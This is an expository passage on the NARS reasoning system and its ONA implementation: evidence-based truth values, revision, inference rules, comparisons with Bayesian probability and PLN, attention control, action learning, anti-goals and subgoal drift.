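For the statement swan → [white], every white swan the system meets is positive evidence, every swan of another colour is negative evidence, and a green bottle is neither. In classical logic, "all swans are white" is equivalent to "everything that is not white is not a swan", which seems to imply that a green bottle helps confirm it. The philosopher Carl Hempel pointed out this oddity in the 1940s, and it does not arise under Wang's definition.

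Shared properties count as evidence too. If birds and swans both have feathers, that supports swan → bird. A property that birds have and swans lack would count against it. NARS adds together the evidence from instances and properties, so its numbers are not simply proportions of individual swans.

With *w*⁺ for the amount of positive evidence and *w* for the total, the two numbers are

*f* = *w*⁺ / *w*  and  *c* = *w* / (*w* + *k*)

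Here *f* is the frequency, *c* is the confidence and *k* is a constant, usually 1. With *k* = 1, confidence is the ratio of the evidence the system has now to the evidence it will have after one more observation. One observation gives a confidence of 0.5, ten give 0.91 and 100 give 0.99. No finite amount of evidence gives a confidence of 1, so the system can always revise its beliefs about the world.

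*Confidence as Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Wang, 2001) describes confidence as the stability of a belief's frequency. It is not the chance that the frequency is correct. A belief that swans are white with frequency 0.5 and confidence 0.999 rests on about 1,000 observations, half of them of white swans. After one more observation, the frequency must lie between *w*⁺/(*w* + 1) and (*w*⁺ + 1)/(*w* + 1), a range of width exactly 1 − *c*.

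NARS can use this scale without having counted any observations. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) compares the unit of evidence to a physical unit such as the metre, which people use without checking every object against the official standard. A user can therefore enter a belief with a confidence of 0.9, and NARS will give it the weight of nine observations, because 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. In the examples in Wang's 2021 paper, every supplied fact has this confidence. Each such fact outweighs eight actual observations, so the user's choice of starting confidence can matter as much as the logic.

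To choose between beliefs, NARS combines the two numbers into an *expectation*:

*e* = *c* (*f* − ½) + ½

The expectation is close to the frequency when there is plenty of evidence and close to one half when there is little. It also depends on the constant *k*, which Wang calls a "personality parameter" with no best value. Suppose one method has worked three times out of three and another nine times out of ten. With *k* = 1, the expectations are about 0.88 and 0.86, so the system narrowly prefers the method with the perfect but short record. With *k* = 10, they are about 0.62 and 0.70, so it prefers the one with the longer record.

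### One more black swan

*Revision* is the rule that merges two bodies of evidence about the same statement. It adds them:

*w*⁺ = *w*₁⁺ + *w*₂⁺  and  *w* = *w*₁ + *w*₂

NARS can do this addition without the original observations. From a stored frequency and confidence, it can recover the amount of evidence using *w* = *c*/(1 − *c*) when *k* = 1, do the addition, and convert the result back to a frequency and confidence.

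Suppose one copy of NARS has seen ten swans, nine of them white, and then sees a black one. Another copy has seen 100 swans, 90 of them white, before it sees the same black swan.

| Swans seen earlier | Belief before (*f*, *c*) | Belief after one black swan (*f*, *c*) |
|---|---|---|
| 10, of which 9 white | (0.90, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.92) |
| 100, of which 90 white | (0.90, 0.99) | (0.89, 0.99) |

The two systems start with the same frequency, but the observation moves one about nine times as far as the other. The reason is easy to derive. Let *x* be 1 for a white swan and 0 for a black one. The old evidence contains *wf* units of positive evidence, so after the new observation

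*f*′ = (*wf* + *x*) / (*w* + 1) = *f* + (*x* − *f*) / (*w* + 1)

This has the same form as the Q-learning correction, but with 1/(*w* + 1) in place of the fixed learning rate *α*. That fraction is 1/11 for the first system and 1/101 for the second. When *k* = 1, it equals 1 − *c*, where *c* is the belief's confidence. Each belief in NARS therefore has its own learning rate, which shrinks as evidence accumulates.

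Because the frequency is the plain average of everything the system has seen, this works well if the proportion of white swans stays the same but badly if it changes. If every swan were black from now on, the system that has seen 100 swans would need 81 black ones in a row before its frequency fell below one half. An estimate of 0.9 with a fixed learning rate of 0.1 would get there after six, but it would keep moving by up to 0.1 with every sighting.

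Wang intended revision to ignore the order in which evidence arrives. *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (Wang, 2013; first presented in 1993) states that new knowledge gets no special priority. According to the 2001 paper, a system can still lose confidence in a belief by forgetting old evidence or finding another explanation for it. How fast NARS adapts to change therefore depends on mechanisms outside the revision rule. Some experiments test this adaptation by reversing the rules of a task midway.

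Adding evidence gives the wrong result if the system counts the same observation twice, which can happen when two beliefs derive from one report. NARS gives each input a serial number and stores with every belief a short list of the serial numbers of its sources. It merges two beliefs only if their lists do not overlap. Otherwise it keeps the one with the higher confidence. Because memory is limited, the program cuts the lists off at a fixed length, so some double counting can still occur.

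Each sighting of the same bird counts as separate evidence. For someone who keeps seeing the one black swan on a small island, "swans are black" may have a high frequency even if that person has read that most swans are white. The system uses the frequency to predict what it will meet next, not to estimate what proportion of the world's swans are black.

### Drawing conclusions from two beliefs

Most inference rules in NARS take two beliefs that share a term and connect the other two terms. *Deduction* follows the chain. From *M* → *P* with truth value (*f*₁, *c*₁) and *S* → *M* with (*f*₂, *c*₂), it derives *S* → *P* with

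*f* = *f*₁*f*₂  and  *c* = *f*₁*f*₂*c*₁*c*₂

Suppose the system accepts that robins are birds and birds are animals, both with (1.0, 0.9). It concludes that robins are animals with (1.0, 0.81). Adding the fact that Tweety is a robin gives "Tweety is an animal" with (1.0, 0.73). Each further step multiplies the confidence by 0.9, so after six steps in total the conclusion has slightly lower confidence than a single direct observation would give it.

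*Induction* generalises from a shared case. From *M* → *P* with (*f*₁, *c*₁) and *M* → *S* with (*f*₂, *c*₂), it derives *S* → *P* with

*f* = *f*₁  and  *c* = *f*₂*c*₁*c*₂ / (*f*₂*c*₁*c*₂ + 1)

The amount of evidence that *M* provides, *w*, is *f*₂*c*₁*c*₂. Each factor is at most 1, so *M* counts for at most one observation. Confidence is *w*/(*w* + 1), so a generalisation from one shared case can never have a confidence above 0.5. In the 1993 version, *k* was 2 rather than 1, and the limit was one third.

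Funakoshi gives an example from a 2015 set of reasoning puzzles for AI. Lily is a swan, Lily is white, and Greg is a swan. What colour is Greg? If each fact has the truth value (1.0, 0.9), induction gives "swans are white" with (1.0, 0.45), and deduction then gives "Greg is white" with (1.0, 0.40), an expectation of 0.70. NARS can thus make a usable guess from one swan and record how weak that guess is.

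Induction across kinds works in the same way. Wang's 1993 example starts with doves and swans, 90 per cent of which fly, and then adds penguins, none of which do. With *k* = 1, doves and swans together give "birds fly" a truth value of (0.90, 0.62). Adding the penguins changes it to (0.60, 0.71). Frequency falls because the penguins are negative evidence, and confidence rises because the total amount of evidence has grown.

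Awkwardly, the same calculation counts doves as one case, even if the belief about them rests on thousands of observations. If someone had described the penguins to the system as ten separate species, the frequency would be 0.15 instead of 0.60. An inductive belief in NARS therefore depends on how the system's experience has divided the world into kinds.

*Abduction* draws a conclusion from a shared property, and the American philosopher Charles Peirce saw it as the logic of explanation. If goldfinches are yellow and Tweety is yellow, then perhaps Tweety is a goldfinch, with a confidence of at most 0.5. *Conversion* reverses a single belief. It derives "birds are swans" with (1.0, 0.47) from "swans are birds" with (1.0, 0.9), and this odd claim has an expectation of 0.74.

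Wang justifies such results by arguing that one swan is a positive case for both "swans are birds" and "birds are swans". Other birds then provide evidence against only "birds are swans", and the two beliefs diverge. Funakoshi doubts that the reversed statement still expresses inheritance. In traditional logic, "no swans are teapots" can be reversed but "all swans are birds" cannot. The reversed belief's low confidence limits the damage, but a system that has met few birds other than swans would hold a poor belief for a while.

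### Revision compared with a gradient step

The swan example is the simplest case of incremental updating. One observation changes two numbers through a handful of arithmetic operations and leaves every other stored belief as it was. Training a neural network on the same observation can also alter other things it has learned, because many facts depend on the same weights.

A toy network could score how white a bird is likely to be by adding two weights, one for large water birds, which include swans and geese, and one for the particular species. Swans and geese both start with a score of 0.9. The network is then trained on a black swan, whose target score is 0, with one gradient step on half the squared error at a learning rate of 0.1. The error is 0.9, so each of the two weights behind the swan's score falls by 0.09. The swan's score drops to 0.72, and the goose's score drops to 0.81 although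 no goose has appeared.

The change to the goose is a sensible generalisation from a single case if dark water birds have moved into the area, but it damages a correct belief if black swans are not evidence about geese. A real network has far more weights and spreads the change more thinly, but sharing weights still produces both generalisation and interference. The plain gradient step also has no equivalent of *w*, so its size does not depend on whether ten or 10,000 earlier examples support the score.

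NARS avoids this interference, but related beliefs change only through further inference. In an example from Wang's 2021 paper, the system has deduced that Tweety is an animal, with (1.0, 0.73), and then receives a denial with (0.0, 0.9). The denial counts for 9 units of evidence and the deduction for about 2.7, so revision gives (0.23, 0.92). Further inference then lowers the frequency of facts used in the deduction. "Tweety is a robin" falls to 0.93 and "robins are birds" to 0.96, even though the user supplied both.

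Each of these changes takes inference steps, and the system has time for only some of them. Until it makes a change, it keeps beliefs that conflict with what it has just learned. Because updates are local, a single update is safe and takes little computation, but generalising from it is a separate task that competes for the system's limited time.

### Derived formulas and design choices

The formulas look equally solid on the page, but some follow from others by algebra and some reflect a designer's judgement.

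| Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Frequency, *f* = *w*⁺/*w* | A definition |
| Revision and the step size 1/(*w* + 1) | Algebra, once evidence is additive |
| Confidence, *c* = *w*/(*w* + *k*) | A choice among infinitely many suitable functions |
| The value *k* = 1 | A free setting |
| The limit of 0.5 on induction | Algebra, given the confidence formula, *k* = 1 and the rule that a shared case counts for at most one unit |
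| The truth values for deduction, induction and abduction | Judgements about extreme cases, plus a choice of multiplication to fill in the rest |

Wang (2001) states that confidence only has to start at zero, rise with the evidence and approach 1. Comparing present evidence with the near future gives one such function. Any other steadily rising function would lead to the same revised frequency, because the system could still recover the amount of evidence, *w*, from the confidence. But the results of deduction and induction would change, because those rules multiply the confidence values directly.

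To construct the truth values for these rules, Wang first decides what the conclusion should be for each combination of 0s and 1s. He then replaces "and" with multiplication, so that the rule also covers values in between. Multiplication is one of several functions that agree with "and" at 0 and 1, and Wang uses it only for quantities that are independent of each other.

Wang has changed his mind about at least one of the extreme cases. The 2001 paper gave deduction the formulas *f* = *f*₁*f*₂/(*f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂) and *c* = *c*₁*c*₂(*f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂). Suppose the system is certain that fish swim and that whales are not fish. The old formulas give "whales swim" a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 1, so the system would be certain that whales do not swim. The current formulas give a confidence of 0, which correctly leaves the question open. The designers of NARS can revise its rules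 in this way, but the system does not revise them from its own experience.

Xu, who is also at Temple, writes that the matching formulas for goals may lack a good justification in existing versions of NARS, including ONA. The logic is still not arbitrary, since the rules fit together and each has a stated reason. But those reasons do not prove that these particular numbers make the best use of a system's experience, which only tests against other formulas could show.

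### The dispute with Bayesian probability

Bayesian probability is the leading rival account of how to learn from evidence. A Bayesian reasoner gives every proposition a probability. When it learns that *E* is true, it replaces the probability of each hypothesis *H* with the probability of *H* given *E*:

*P*(*H* | *E*) = *P*(*H* and *E*) / *P*(*E*)

Wang's 1993 paper argues that this cannot be a general rule for revising beliefs, because it restricts what the reasoner can learn. *E* has to be either true or false, belong to the set of propositions the reasoner started with, and have an earlier probability above zero. The background knowledge used to set the starting probabilities has no such restrictions. For example, a designer who knows that a bird called Tweety cannot fly may use that fact in setting the probability that birds fly, but the reasoner cannot learn the same fact later if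 its propositions never mention Tweety.

Jeffrey's rule, a well-known extension of Bayesian conditioning, allows evidence such as "the probability of *A* is now 0.7". Wang objects that the new figure then completely replaces the old one, whereas people usually strike a balance between old and new evidence. Balancing them requires knowing how much evidence lies behind each figure, which a single probability does not show. A probability of 0.5 might come from complete ignorance or from 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. *The limitation of Bayesianism* (Wang, 2004, *Artificial Intelligence*) restates the argument and concludes that one probability for each belief is not enough for a system that has to revise its beliefs.

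Prominent Bayesians had already addressed the point about ignorance. Peter Cheeseman had argued that a second number is unnecessary, since a single value and a whole distribution lead to the same decision. Wang partly agreed about decisions but replied that the two differ in what happens when more evidence arrives. Judea Pearl proposed measuring confidence by how much a probability would shift given the various things the reasoner might learn. Wang answered that this measure covers only the possibilities the reasoner has already listed.

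Wang is right about a system that stores one probability per belief and throws away the evidence. Bayesian statisticians, however, often keep the evidence. A statistician who does not know what proportion of swans are white can give a probability to every possible proportion, using a curve called a beta distribution. Two numbers describe the curve, and each sighting adds 1 to one of them. If both numbers start at *k*/2, the probability that the next swan is white is

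(*w*⁺ + *k*/2) / (*w* + *k*)

which is exactly Wang's expectation. For nine white swans out of ten, both methods give 0.86. In this simple case, then, NARS and a standard Bayesian method keep equivalent records and make the same prediction.

Wang's 2001 paper acknowledges the resemblance and notes that the statistician Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability gives the same lower and upper limits on the frequency, under certain assumptions. According to Wang, the remaining difference is what the numbers refer to. The statistician assumes that there is a true proportion to estimate, while NARS uses only a record of past cases, because the proportion may never settle down. Wang also argues that putting a probability on a probability leads to a third probability, and so on without end, whereas confidence needs no further number. A confidence of *c* now will become 1/(2 − *c*) after *k*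 more units of evidence.

Wang's strongest remaining point is that NARS can accept an unfamiliar term at any time and start collecting evidence about it, while a Bayesian reasoner needs its list of propositions in advance. In return, NARS gives up the Bayesian guarantee that beliefs never contradict one another. Wang says that its beliefs do not form a single consistent probability distribution, since each one summarises its own evidence. This trade-off is reasonable for a system short of time, because just 30 yes-or-no propositions have more than a billion possible combinations.

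### Comparison with Probabilistic Logic Networks

Goertzel and colleagues developed Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) to keep some of the attractions of NARS within probability theory. PLN also attaches two numbers to each statement, a *strength*, which estimates a probability, and a *confidence*. Unlike NARS, it also gives probabilities to terms. The probability of "swan" is the chance that a randomly chosen object, in the context at hand, is a swan. PLN needs these probabilities to reason backwards, because working out how likely a bird is to be a swan requires knowing how common swans are compared with birds. NARS has no base rates, which is why it can convert "swans are birds" into an overoptimistic "birds are swans".

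Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence*, compared the two systems when term probabilities are too uncertain to be of much use. He simplified the PLN formulas by assuming that the unknown ratios average out to 1 and that the remaining terms are negligible, then compared strength times confidence in PLN with frequency times confidence in NARS. For deduction and induction, the premises had strengths of 0.6 and 0.7 and confidences of 0.8 and 0.9. For abduction, the strengths were 0.5 and 0.4 and the confidences 0.7 and 0.6.

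| Rule | PLN | NARS as Goertzel computed it | NARS with the current deduction formula and *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0.302 | 0.302 | 0.127 |
| Induction | 0.302 | 0.301 | 0.201 |
| Abduction | 0.084 | 0.118 | 0.069 |

Goertzel's two main matches depend on the settings. The NARS column uses the 2001 deduction formula, for which the product is always *f*₁*f*₂*c*₁*c*₂, as in the simplified PLN. It also uses *k* = 0.5 instead of the usual 1. With the current formula and the usual *k*, the NARS values for deduction and induction are well below PLN's, while the value for abduction moves closer. A second PLN deduction formula, which assumes that concepts have a simple geometrical shape, gave 0.232 and matched neither version of NARS.

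The product is also a doubtful measure because it is zero both for a statement that all the evidence contradicts and for a statement about which the system has no evidence. NARS's own expectation value separates these cases: it is near zero for the contradicted statement and one half for the unknown one.

Goertzel calls the analysis heuristic and adds that the two systems usually differ greatly once term probabilities are well known. The comparison suggests that NARS's rules behave somewhat like a rough probabilistic calculation when there is little background knowledge. PLN can use good base rates, which NARS's basic rules leave out, but the comparison does not show which system makes better predictions when they are available.

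### Wason's cards and the Linda problem

Psychologists have long judged human reasoning by the standards of logic and probability, which people often fail to meet. Kilic and Wang (2015), in *NARS as a Normative Model of Cognition*, argue that some of these apparent errors look reasonable by the standards of NARS. They apply the same account to children's U-shaped learning, in which a child says "went", later switches to "goed", and then returns to "went".

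In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, people see four cards showing, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The correct choice in classical logic is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Many people choose E and 4.

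Wang traces the disagreement to different ideas of what counts as evidence. In classical logic, the rule is either true or false, and turning over the 4 cannot refute it. In NARS, an if–then belief has a degree of support, which a vowel behind the 4 would increase, so turning over the 4 is sensible. But a vowel behind the 7 would also be evidence, and people tend not to turn that card over. The definition of evidence explains why people choose the 4, but something else, such as limited attention, must explain why they neglect the 7.

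In the Linda problem, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda as a bright, outspoken woman who was deeply concerned about social justice as a student. Most people judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a bank teller. This judgment violates the rules of probability, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

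NARS can reach the popular answer because it counts shared properties as evidence. Suppose it associates three properties with bank tellers, and Linda has one of them. Suppose it also associates those three and three more with feminist bank tellers, and Linda has four of the six. Then "Linda is a bank teller" has a frequency of 0.33, and "Linda is a feminist bank teller" has a frequency of 0.67. This is a reasonable measure of how well Linda fits each description, and it may be close to what people have in mind when they answer.

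Wang's 2001 paper interprets the expectation as the price a system would accept for a bet on a statement, and requires the prices of a statement and its negation to add up to 1 so that nobody can trap the system into a certain loss. That requirement does not protect a system that puts a higher price on "feminist bank teller" than on "bank teller". An opponent could sell the system a bet on "feminist bank teller" at the higher price, buy from it a bet on "bank teller" at the lower price, and profit whatever Linda does for a living.

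NARS also has a rule that avoids the Linda error. In the 2021 paper, it combines "Tweety is yellow", with a confidence of 0.9, and "Tweety is a bird", with 0.81, into "Tweety is a yellow bird", with 0.73. A conjunction built this way is never better supported than its parts. Whether NARS makes the error therefore depends on which evidence it has used by the time it must answer.

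## How the system divides its attention and learns to act

The logic of NARS determines what follows from any two beliefs, but not which beliefs to combine. A memory of 3,000 beliefs contains about 4.5 million pairs, and a system that has to answer soon can try only a few of them. The *control mechanism* chooses which ones to try. The mechanism described in *The Conceptual Design of OpenNARS 3.1.0* (Wang, Hammer and colleagues, 2020) borrows an idea from operating systems, which share one processor among many programs. Each task gets some of the time, and the system may set any task aside unfinished.

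### One working cycle

ONA repeats a short cycle for as long as it runs. Hammer and Lofthouse set it out in their 2020 paper on OpenNARS for Applications. Observations, goals and the conclusions that the program derives all enter as *events*. An event is a Narsese sentence with a truth value, a time of occurrence and a *priority* between 0 and 1. In each cycle, ONA does the following:

1. It takes the events with the highest priority out of a queue of fixed size.
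2. It combines recent observations into sequences and records which events followed which.
3. It handles new goals, either by acting or by working backwards to what they require.
4. It pairs the selected events with related beliefs and applies the rules of NAL.
5. It lowers the priority of everything in memory slightly.
6. It returns the selected events to the queue with a reduced priority.

The program stores its beliefs in *concepts*, each named after a term. The concept "swan → bird", for example, holds the current belief about that statement, the latest observation of it, and links from the events that predict it. Most rules of NAL combine beliefs that share a term, so the program can find usable premises without searching its whole memory. An incoming event raises the priority of the matching concept, which keeps recent topics active. In step 4, ONA adjusts a threshold so that roughly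 the same number of concepts takes part in each cycle, which keeps the cycle time about the same however much is in memory.

A new observation has priority 1. ONA calculates the priority of a derived event by multiplying four numbers: the priority of the event that triggered the inference, the priority of the concept that supplied the belief, the expectation of the conclusion, and 1/log₂(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of elements in the conclusion. "Swan → bird" has three elements, counting the arrow, so the last factor is one half. If the triggering event has priority 1, the concept has priority 0.8 and the conclusion has expectation 0.9, the new event's priority is 0.36. If the conclusion had seven elements instead, its priority would be 0.24. A conclusion always ranks below the event that led to it, and without new input all priorities fall towards zero, so the program can recover from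 a burst of activity.

When the queue is full, a new event pushes out the one with the lowest priority. When concept memory is full, the least *useful* concept goes. ONA measures usefulness by

*u* = *r* / (*r* + 1), where *r* = number of uses / (time since last use + 1)

Suppose ONA has used one concept 1,000 times, but not in the last 9,999 steps. Its *r* is 0.1 and its usefulness is 0.09. A concept used only once, four steps ago, has a usefulness of 0.17, so ONA discards the well-practised concept first. NARS can therefore lose an old skill, but not through the interference that causes catastrophic forgetting in neural networks. When ONA needs space, it removes a whole concept and leaves the beliefs in other concepts unchanged.

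### Weighted chance or highest priority

The research version, OpenNARS, stores its tasks, links and concepts in containers called "bags". A bag has a fixed size and drops its lowest-priority item when full. OpenNARS selects items from a bag by weighted lottery, so an item with priority 0.8 comes up about four times as often as one with priority 0.2. Wang and colleagues rejected a strict ranking because the system rarely finishes a task completely. High-ranking tasks could then occupy the program indefinitely while low-ranking ones got no processing, even though the ranking rests on incomplete knowledge. The lottery occasionally selects a low-priority item, which can rise in priority if it proves useful.

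ONA selects the events with the highest priority. Each use lowers an event's priority, so lower-priority events can also get a turn, as they would in a lottery. For example, if each use halved an event's priority, one that started at 0.8 would be level with an unused event at 0.2 after two turns. An event near the bottom of a crowded queue may still be dropped before its turn.

Hammer and Lofthouse compared the two programs on a puzzle in which the system has to undo a screw without a screwdriver. Given some facts about objects and their properties, it has to work out that it can melt and reshape a toothbrush. According to the OpenNARS for Applications paper, ONA found this solution consistently within 30 inference steps, while the research version often needed 100,000 or more. Since the two programs use nearly the same logic, the result suggests that control matters a great deal. But ONA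 also separates reasoning about actions from reasoning about kinds of things, so either that change or taking the top event instead of using a lottery could explain the difference.

In 2020, Wang and colleagues called the language and logic of NARS relatively stable but its control mechanism "still under study and development". Their design gives each item a *durability*, which sets how fast its priority fades, and a *quality*, which sets a long-term floor for that priority. They offer alternatives for many of the formulas that combine these numbers, and they left open, for instance, whether a concept with unpleasant associations should get more attention or less. They argue that no formula can be optimal when the future is unknown, and that each one gives the system a different "personality". Hammer and Lofthouse were similarly tentative about ONA's practice of admitting new input to memory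 ahead of derived conclusions.

A gap in the control mechanism matters because Wang's main argument for NARS is that it copes with too little time and memory, and that is the control mechanism's job. The mechanism is also largely fixed. Wang and colleagues write that the system does not learn its attention formulas from experience, although it may adjust some settings. They planned "mental operations" with which it could steer itself, for example by deliberately activating a concept. In the transformer, the type of network behind most language models, training sets the weights that determine which parts of the input matter for each word. A transformer therefore learns much of its attention policy before use, while the designers of NARS write most of its policy by hand.

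### Learning what an action leads to

NARS stores its practical knowledge as *procedural implications*. The belief

(light, press) ⇒ food

means that if the light is on and the system presses the button, food follows. Hammer (2022), in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory*, explains how ONA learns such beliefs. The program keeps its most recent events in a sliding window, which held 20 events in Hammer's experiments. When food appears, ONA looks back through the window and applies the induction rule to each earlier combination of an event and an action. Every combination gains some evidence, including irrelevant ones. Those that keep preceding food gain more as the experience repeats.

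Recent events gain more evidence than distant ones. For each time step between the two events, ONA multiplies the evidence by a constant β less than 1. If β is 0.8 and both events have a confidence of 0.9, food that arrives one step after the press contributes 0.65 units of evidence, and food that arrives five steps after it contributes 0.27. Reinforcement learning algorithms also have to assign credit for a result to earlier actions, and they often use *eligibility traces*, which are fading records of recent situations and actions.

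Failure is harder to record, because a missing result might be late. ONA assumes failure in advance, so it needs no deadline. As soon as the light and the press have occurred, it adds a little negative evidence to the implication. If the food then comes, the positive evidence outweighs the negative evidence.

This has a side effect on the numbers. Suppose each prediction costs 0.1 units of negative evidence and each success adds 0.65 units of positive evidence. If food follows a proportion *p* of the presses, the frequency of the implication settles near

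0.65*p* / (0.65*p* + 0.1)

The implication's frequency is 0.87 if food always follows, 0.76 if it follows half the time and 0.39 if it follows one time in ten. More reliable implications still rank higher, but frequency no longer equals the rate of success, and it makes mediocre rules look better than they are. The designer sets the size of the penalty and so partly decides how readily ONA relies on a mediocre rule.

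To limit memory use, ONA keeps only a fixed number of implications for each outcome and drops those with the lowest expectation. Implications can contain variables, which let ONA generalise. In one demonstration by Hammer and Lofthouse, ONA watched a user go to two switches in turn and activate them. ONA then went to a third switch, which it had not seen anyone use, and activated it. Later versions of ONA replaced the window with a separate step for reasoning about time, so that implications can also start from events that ONA has derived.

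### From a goal to an action

A goal is an event that the system tries to bring about, such as "food!". The designers of NARS defined how strongly it should pursue each goal in terms of belief, using an imaginary statement *D* that stands for a state in which all the system's goals are satisfied. The *desire value* of food is the truth value of "food ⇒ *D*". Nobody has to specify *D*, because it cancels out of the calculations, and NARS can use the deduction rule on goals as it does on beliefs.

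To process a goal, ONA collects the implications that lead to it. For each one, it combines the goal's desire value with the implication's truth value, and then with the evidence that the required condition holds now. If the best resulting action has an expectation above a preset *decision threshold*, ONA carries it out. Otherwise, it turns the missing conditions into subgoals, which enter the queue and compete for attention.

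In the following example, the threshold is 0.6 and the room is dark. ONA has already learned that pressing the button when the room is light brings food, and that flipping a switch when it is dark usually brings light. The figures in the last row come from a worked example by Xu.

| What ONA does | What it uses | Desire value | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the goal "food!" | The user's input | (1.00, 0.90) | 0.95 |
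| Considers pressing | (light, press) ⇒ food (1.00, 0.99), but there is no light | No evidence | 0.50 |
| Derives the subgoal "light!" | The same implication | (1.00, 0.89) | 0.95 |
| Considers flipping the switch, and flips it | (dark, flip) ⇒ light (0.90, 0.80), and it is dark (1.00, 0.90) | (0.90, 0.52) | 0.71 |
| Returns to "food!" and presses | (light, press) ⇒ food, and there is now light (1.00, 0.90) | (1.00, 0.80) | 0.90 |

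ONA assembled the plan from two separate beliefs and may never have experienced the whole sequence from darkness to food. A Q-learning table, by contrast, would need enough experience for the value of food to spread back to the dark room. The plan also depends on attention, because "food!" has to keep enough priority to be processed again after the light comes on.

ONA multiplies the frequencies of the implications in a chain, which limits how far ahead it can plan. If each implication has a frequency of 0.9, a chain of six has a frequency of 0.53 and a chain of seven has 0.48. For the chain of seven, the expectation is below one half however much evidence there is, so ONA will not take the first step if its decision threshold is one half or more. Long plans need very reliable steps, or larger steps that the system has learned as units.

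A new copy of ONA has no implications and therefore no basis for choosing an action. It starts with *motor babbling*, which means trying actions at random. Reinforcement learners also explore randomly, often on a schedule that reduces exploration over time. Hammer rejects such schedules because a system that has to keep adapting cannot determine when it should stop exploring. ONA babbles less as the expectation of its best action rises. Its exploration therefore depends on what it has learned, but a fairly good action can suppress the search for a better one. For example, if the button brings food eight times out of ten, ONA may rarely try the lever that always brings food.

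### Differences from the reinforcement-learning model

In *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI* (2015), Wang and Hammer contrast this way of deciding with reinforcement learning and decision theory. They say the traditional models assume that the applicable actions are known, that the agent's beliefs form a probability distribution over the possible next states, that one function gives the value of every state, and that there is enough computing time to run the selection procedure. They accept that these assumptions suit many practical problems, but think a general-purpose system cannot rely on any of them.

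Standard Q-learning assumes that the present state and action determine the probabilities of what comes next. This assumption, called the *Markov property*, requires the description of the state to include everything relevant. An ONA event describes only one aspect of a situation, such as the light being on. If a room has ten features that can each be on or off, it has 1,024 possible states, and a rule that mentions only the light applies in 512 of them. Wang and Hammer add that in a changing environment a complete state may never recur, whereas the light will come on again. But a partial description can leave out something important. If the button works only when the hopper is full, the rule about the light will have a middling frequency until the system takes the hopper into account.

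This argument is strongest against tabular reinforcement learning, which stores a separate entry for each state. Wang and Hammer concede that a reinforcement learner becomes "statement-based" if a classifier groups similar states for it. A neural network does something close to that when it responds to features common to many states, so the argument is much weaker against deep reinforcement learning.

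The traditional models also need one number that sums up everything the agent should care about. NARS can have several goals that arrive at different times and conflict with one another, and it uses the revision rule to combine their effects on an action. Suppose hunger gives "go outside" a desire value of (0.9, 0.8), based on four units of evidence, and the goal of staying dry gives it (0.1, 0.67), based on about two. The combined value is (0.63, 0.86), with an expectation of 0.61. If the threshold is 0.6, the system goes out, but it would stay in if the goal of staying dry were slightly stronger.

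Weighing food against staying dry is still difficult when beliefs are kept separate from goals. With a reward function, the designer has to specify the trade-off. In NARS, the trade-off depends on the strength of the original goals and on how much evidence links each of them to the action, which people may find harder to predict or correct.

The third difference is that NARS can choose not to act. A standard reinforcement learner chooses the best available action at every step, even if all of them are bad. NARS decides separately whether each candidate has enough support to pursue, so it may pursue several or none. A designer can get a similar effect in reinforcement learning by adding "do nothing" to the list of actions, as Hammer did for the Q-learner when comparing it with ONA in games.

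### Avoiding something and pursuing its absence

NARS users have usually written avoidance goals such as "avoid being hurt" in the form "not hurt!", but in July 2026 Xu showed that this convention can lead to absurd behaviour.

In Xu's example, pressing a button while a light is on is followed by hurt with a frequency of 0.7. Pressing in general is followed by no hurt with a frequency of 0.9, because the light is usually off. A sensible agent would not press the button, because pressing is dangerous when the light is on and pointless when it is off. But NARS has the goal "not hurt" and a belief that pressing leads to it. Deduction therefore makes pressing a means to the goal, with a frequency of 0.9 and an expectation of about 0.85. When the light comes on, the reason against pressing has a frequency of only 0.7, so the system may still press the button and get hurt.

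Xu traces the paradox to an ambiguity. "Not hurt!" can mean that the absence of hurt is something to achieve, which makes anything that precedes it look useful. It can also mean that hurt is something to avoid, which is a reason against whatever causes it but no reason to do anything else. Xu therefore gives avoidance its own sentence type, the *anti-goal*. If *A* leads to *C* and *C* is an anti-goal, then *A* becomes one too. With hurt as an anti-goal, pressing in the light also becomes an anti-goal, and the fact that pressing is usually harmless no longer counts in its favour.

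Some dangers do call for action, such as turning on a fan to stop a machine from overheating. Xu adds a "prevent" operation for these, which here requires that the machine overheat without the fan but not with it. ONA's window has no such requirement. It counts whatever follows an action as its effect, including things that would have happened anyway.

Xu tested the proposal on a small purpose-built program in four cases: pressing a button to get food, leaving it alone to avoid hurt, pressing it to prevent hurt, and leaving it alone to keep food coming. In each run, the program spent 80 cycles on motor babbling and then 80 following its own goals, and it settled on the right behaviour in every case. This confirms that the new rules work as Xu intended in a world with one light and one button. However, the rule for recognising prevention was hand-coded, and the test does not establish whether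 a full system could find the relevant contrasts among thousands of events.

Xu points out that people find the same two cases harder. In a 2012 experiment by Marc Guitart-Masip and colleagues, participants learned more easily to act for a reward and to hold back to avoid a punishment than to hold back for a reward or act to avoid a punishment. The parallel is suggestive, although Xu acknowledges that the psychologists explain their result by a very different mechanism. It matters more for NARS that such a basic question was still unsettled in 2026, after decades of work on the logic. Reinforcement learning avoids this paradox by giving harmful outcomes a negative reward.

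### Goals that drift

NARS treats subgoals as independent of the goals that produced them. Once the system has derived "light!" from "food!", it may pursue "light!" even after the need for food has passed. In *The self-organization of goals*, a chapter of *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang calls this "goal alienation". The term covers cases in which a derived goal no longer serves its parent goal or even works against it.

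Wang gives two reasons for the design. A system short of time and memory cannot keep track of where every goal came from, and a derived goal may turn out to serve other purposes later. The one safeguard is that before acting on a derived goal, NARS uses it to adjust the desire value of the event, so that conflicting goals can count against it. This works only for conflicts that the system has had time to consider.

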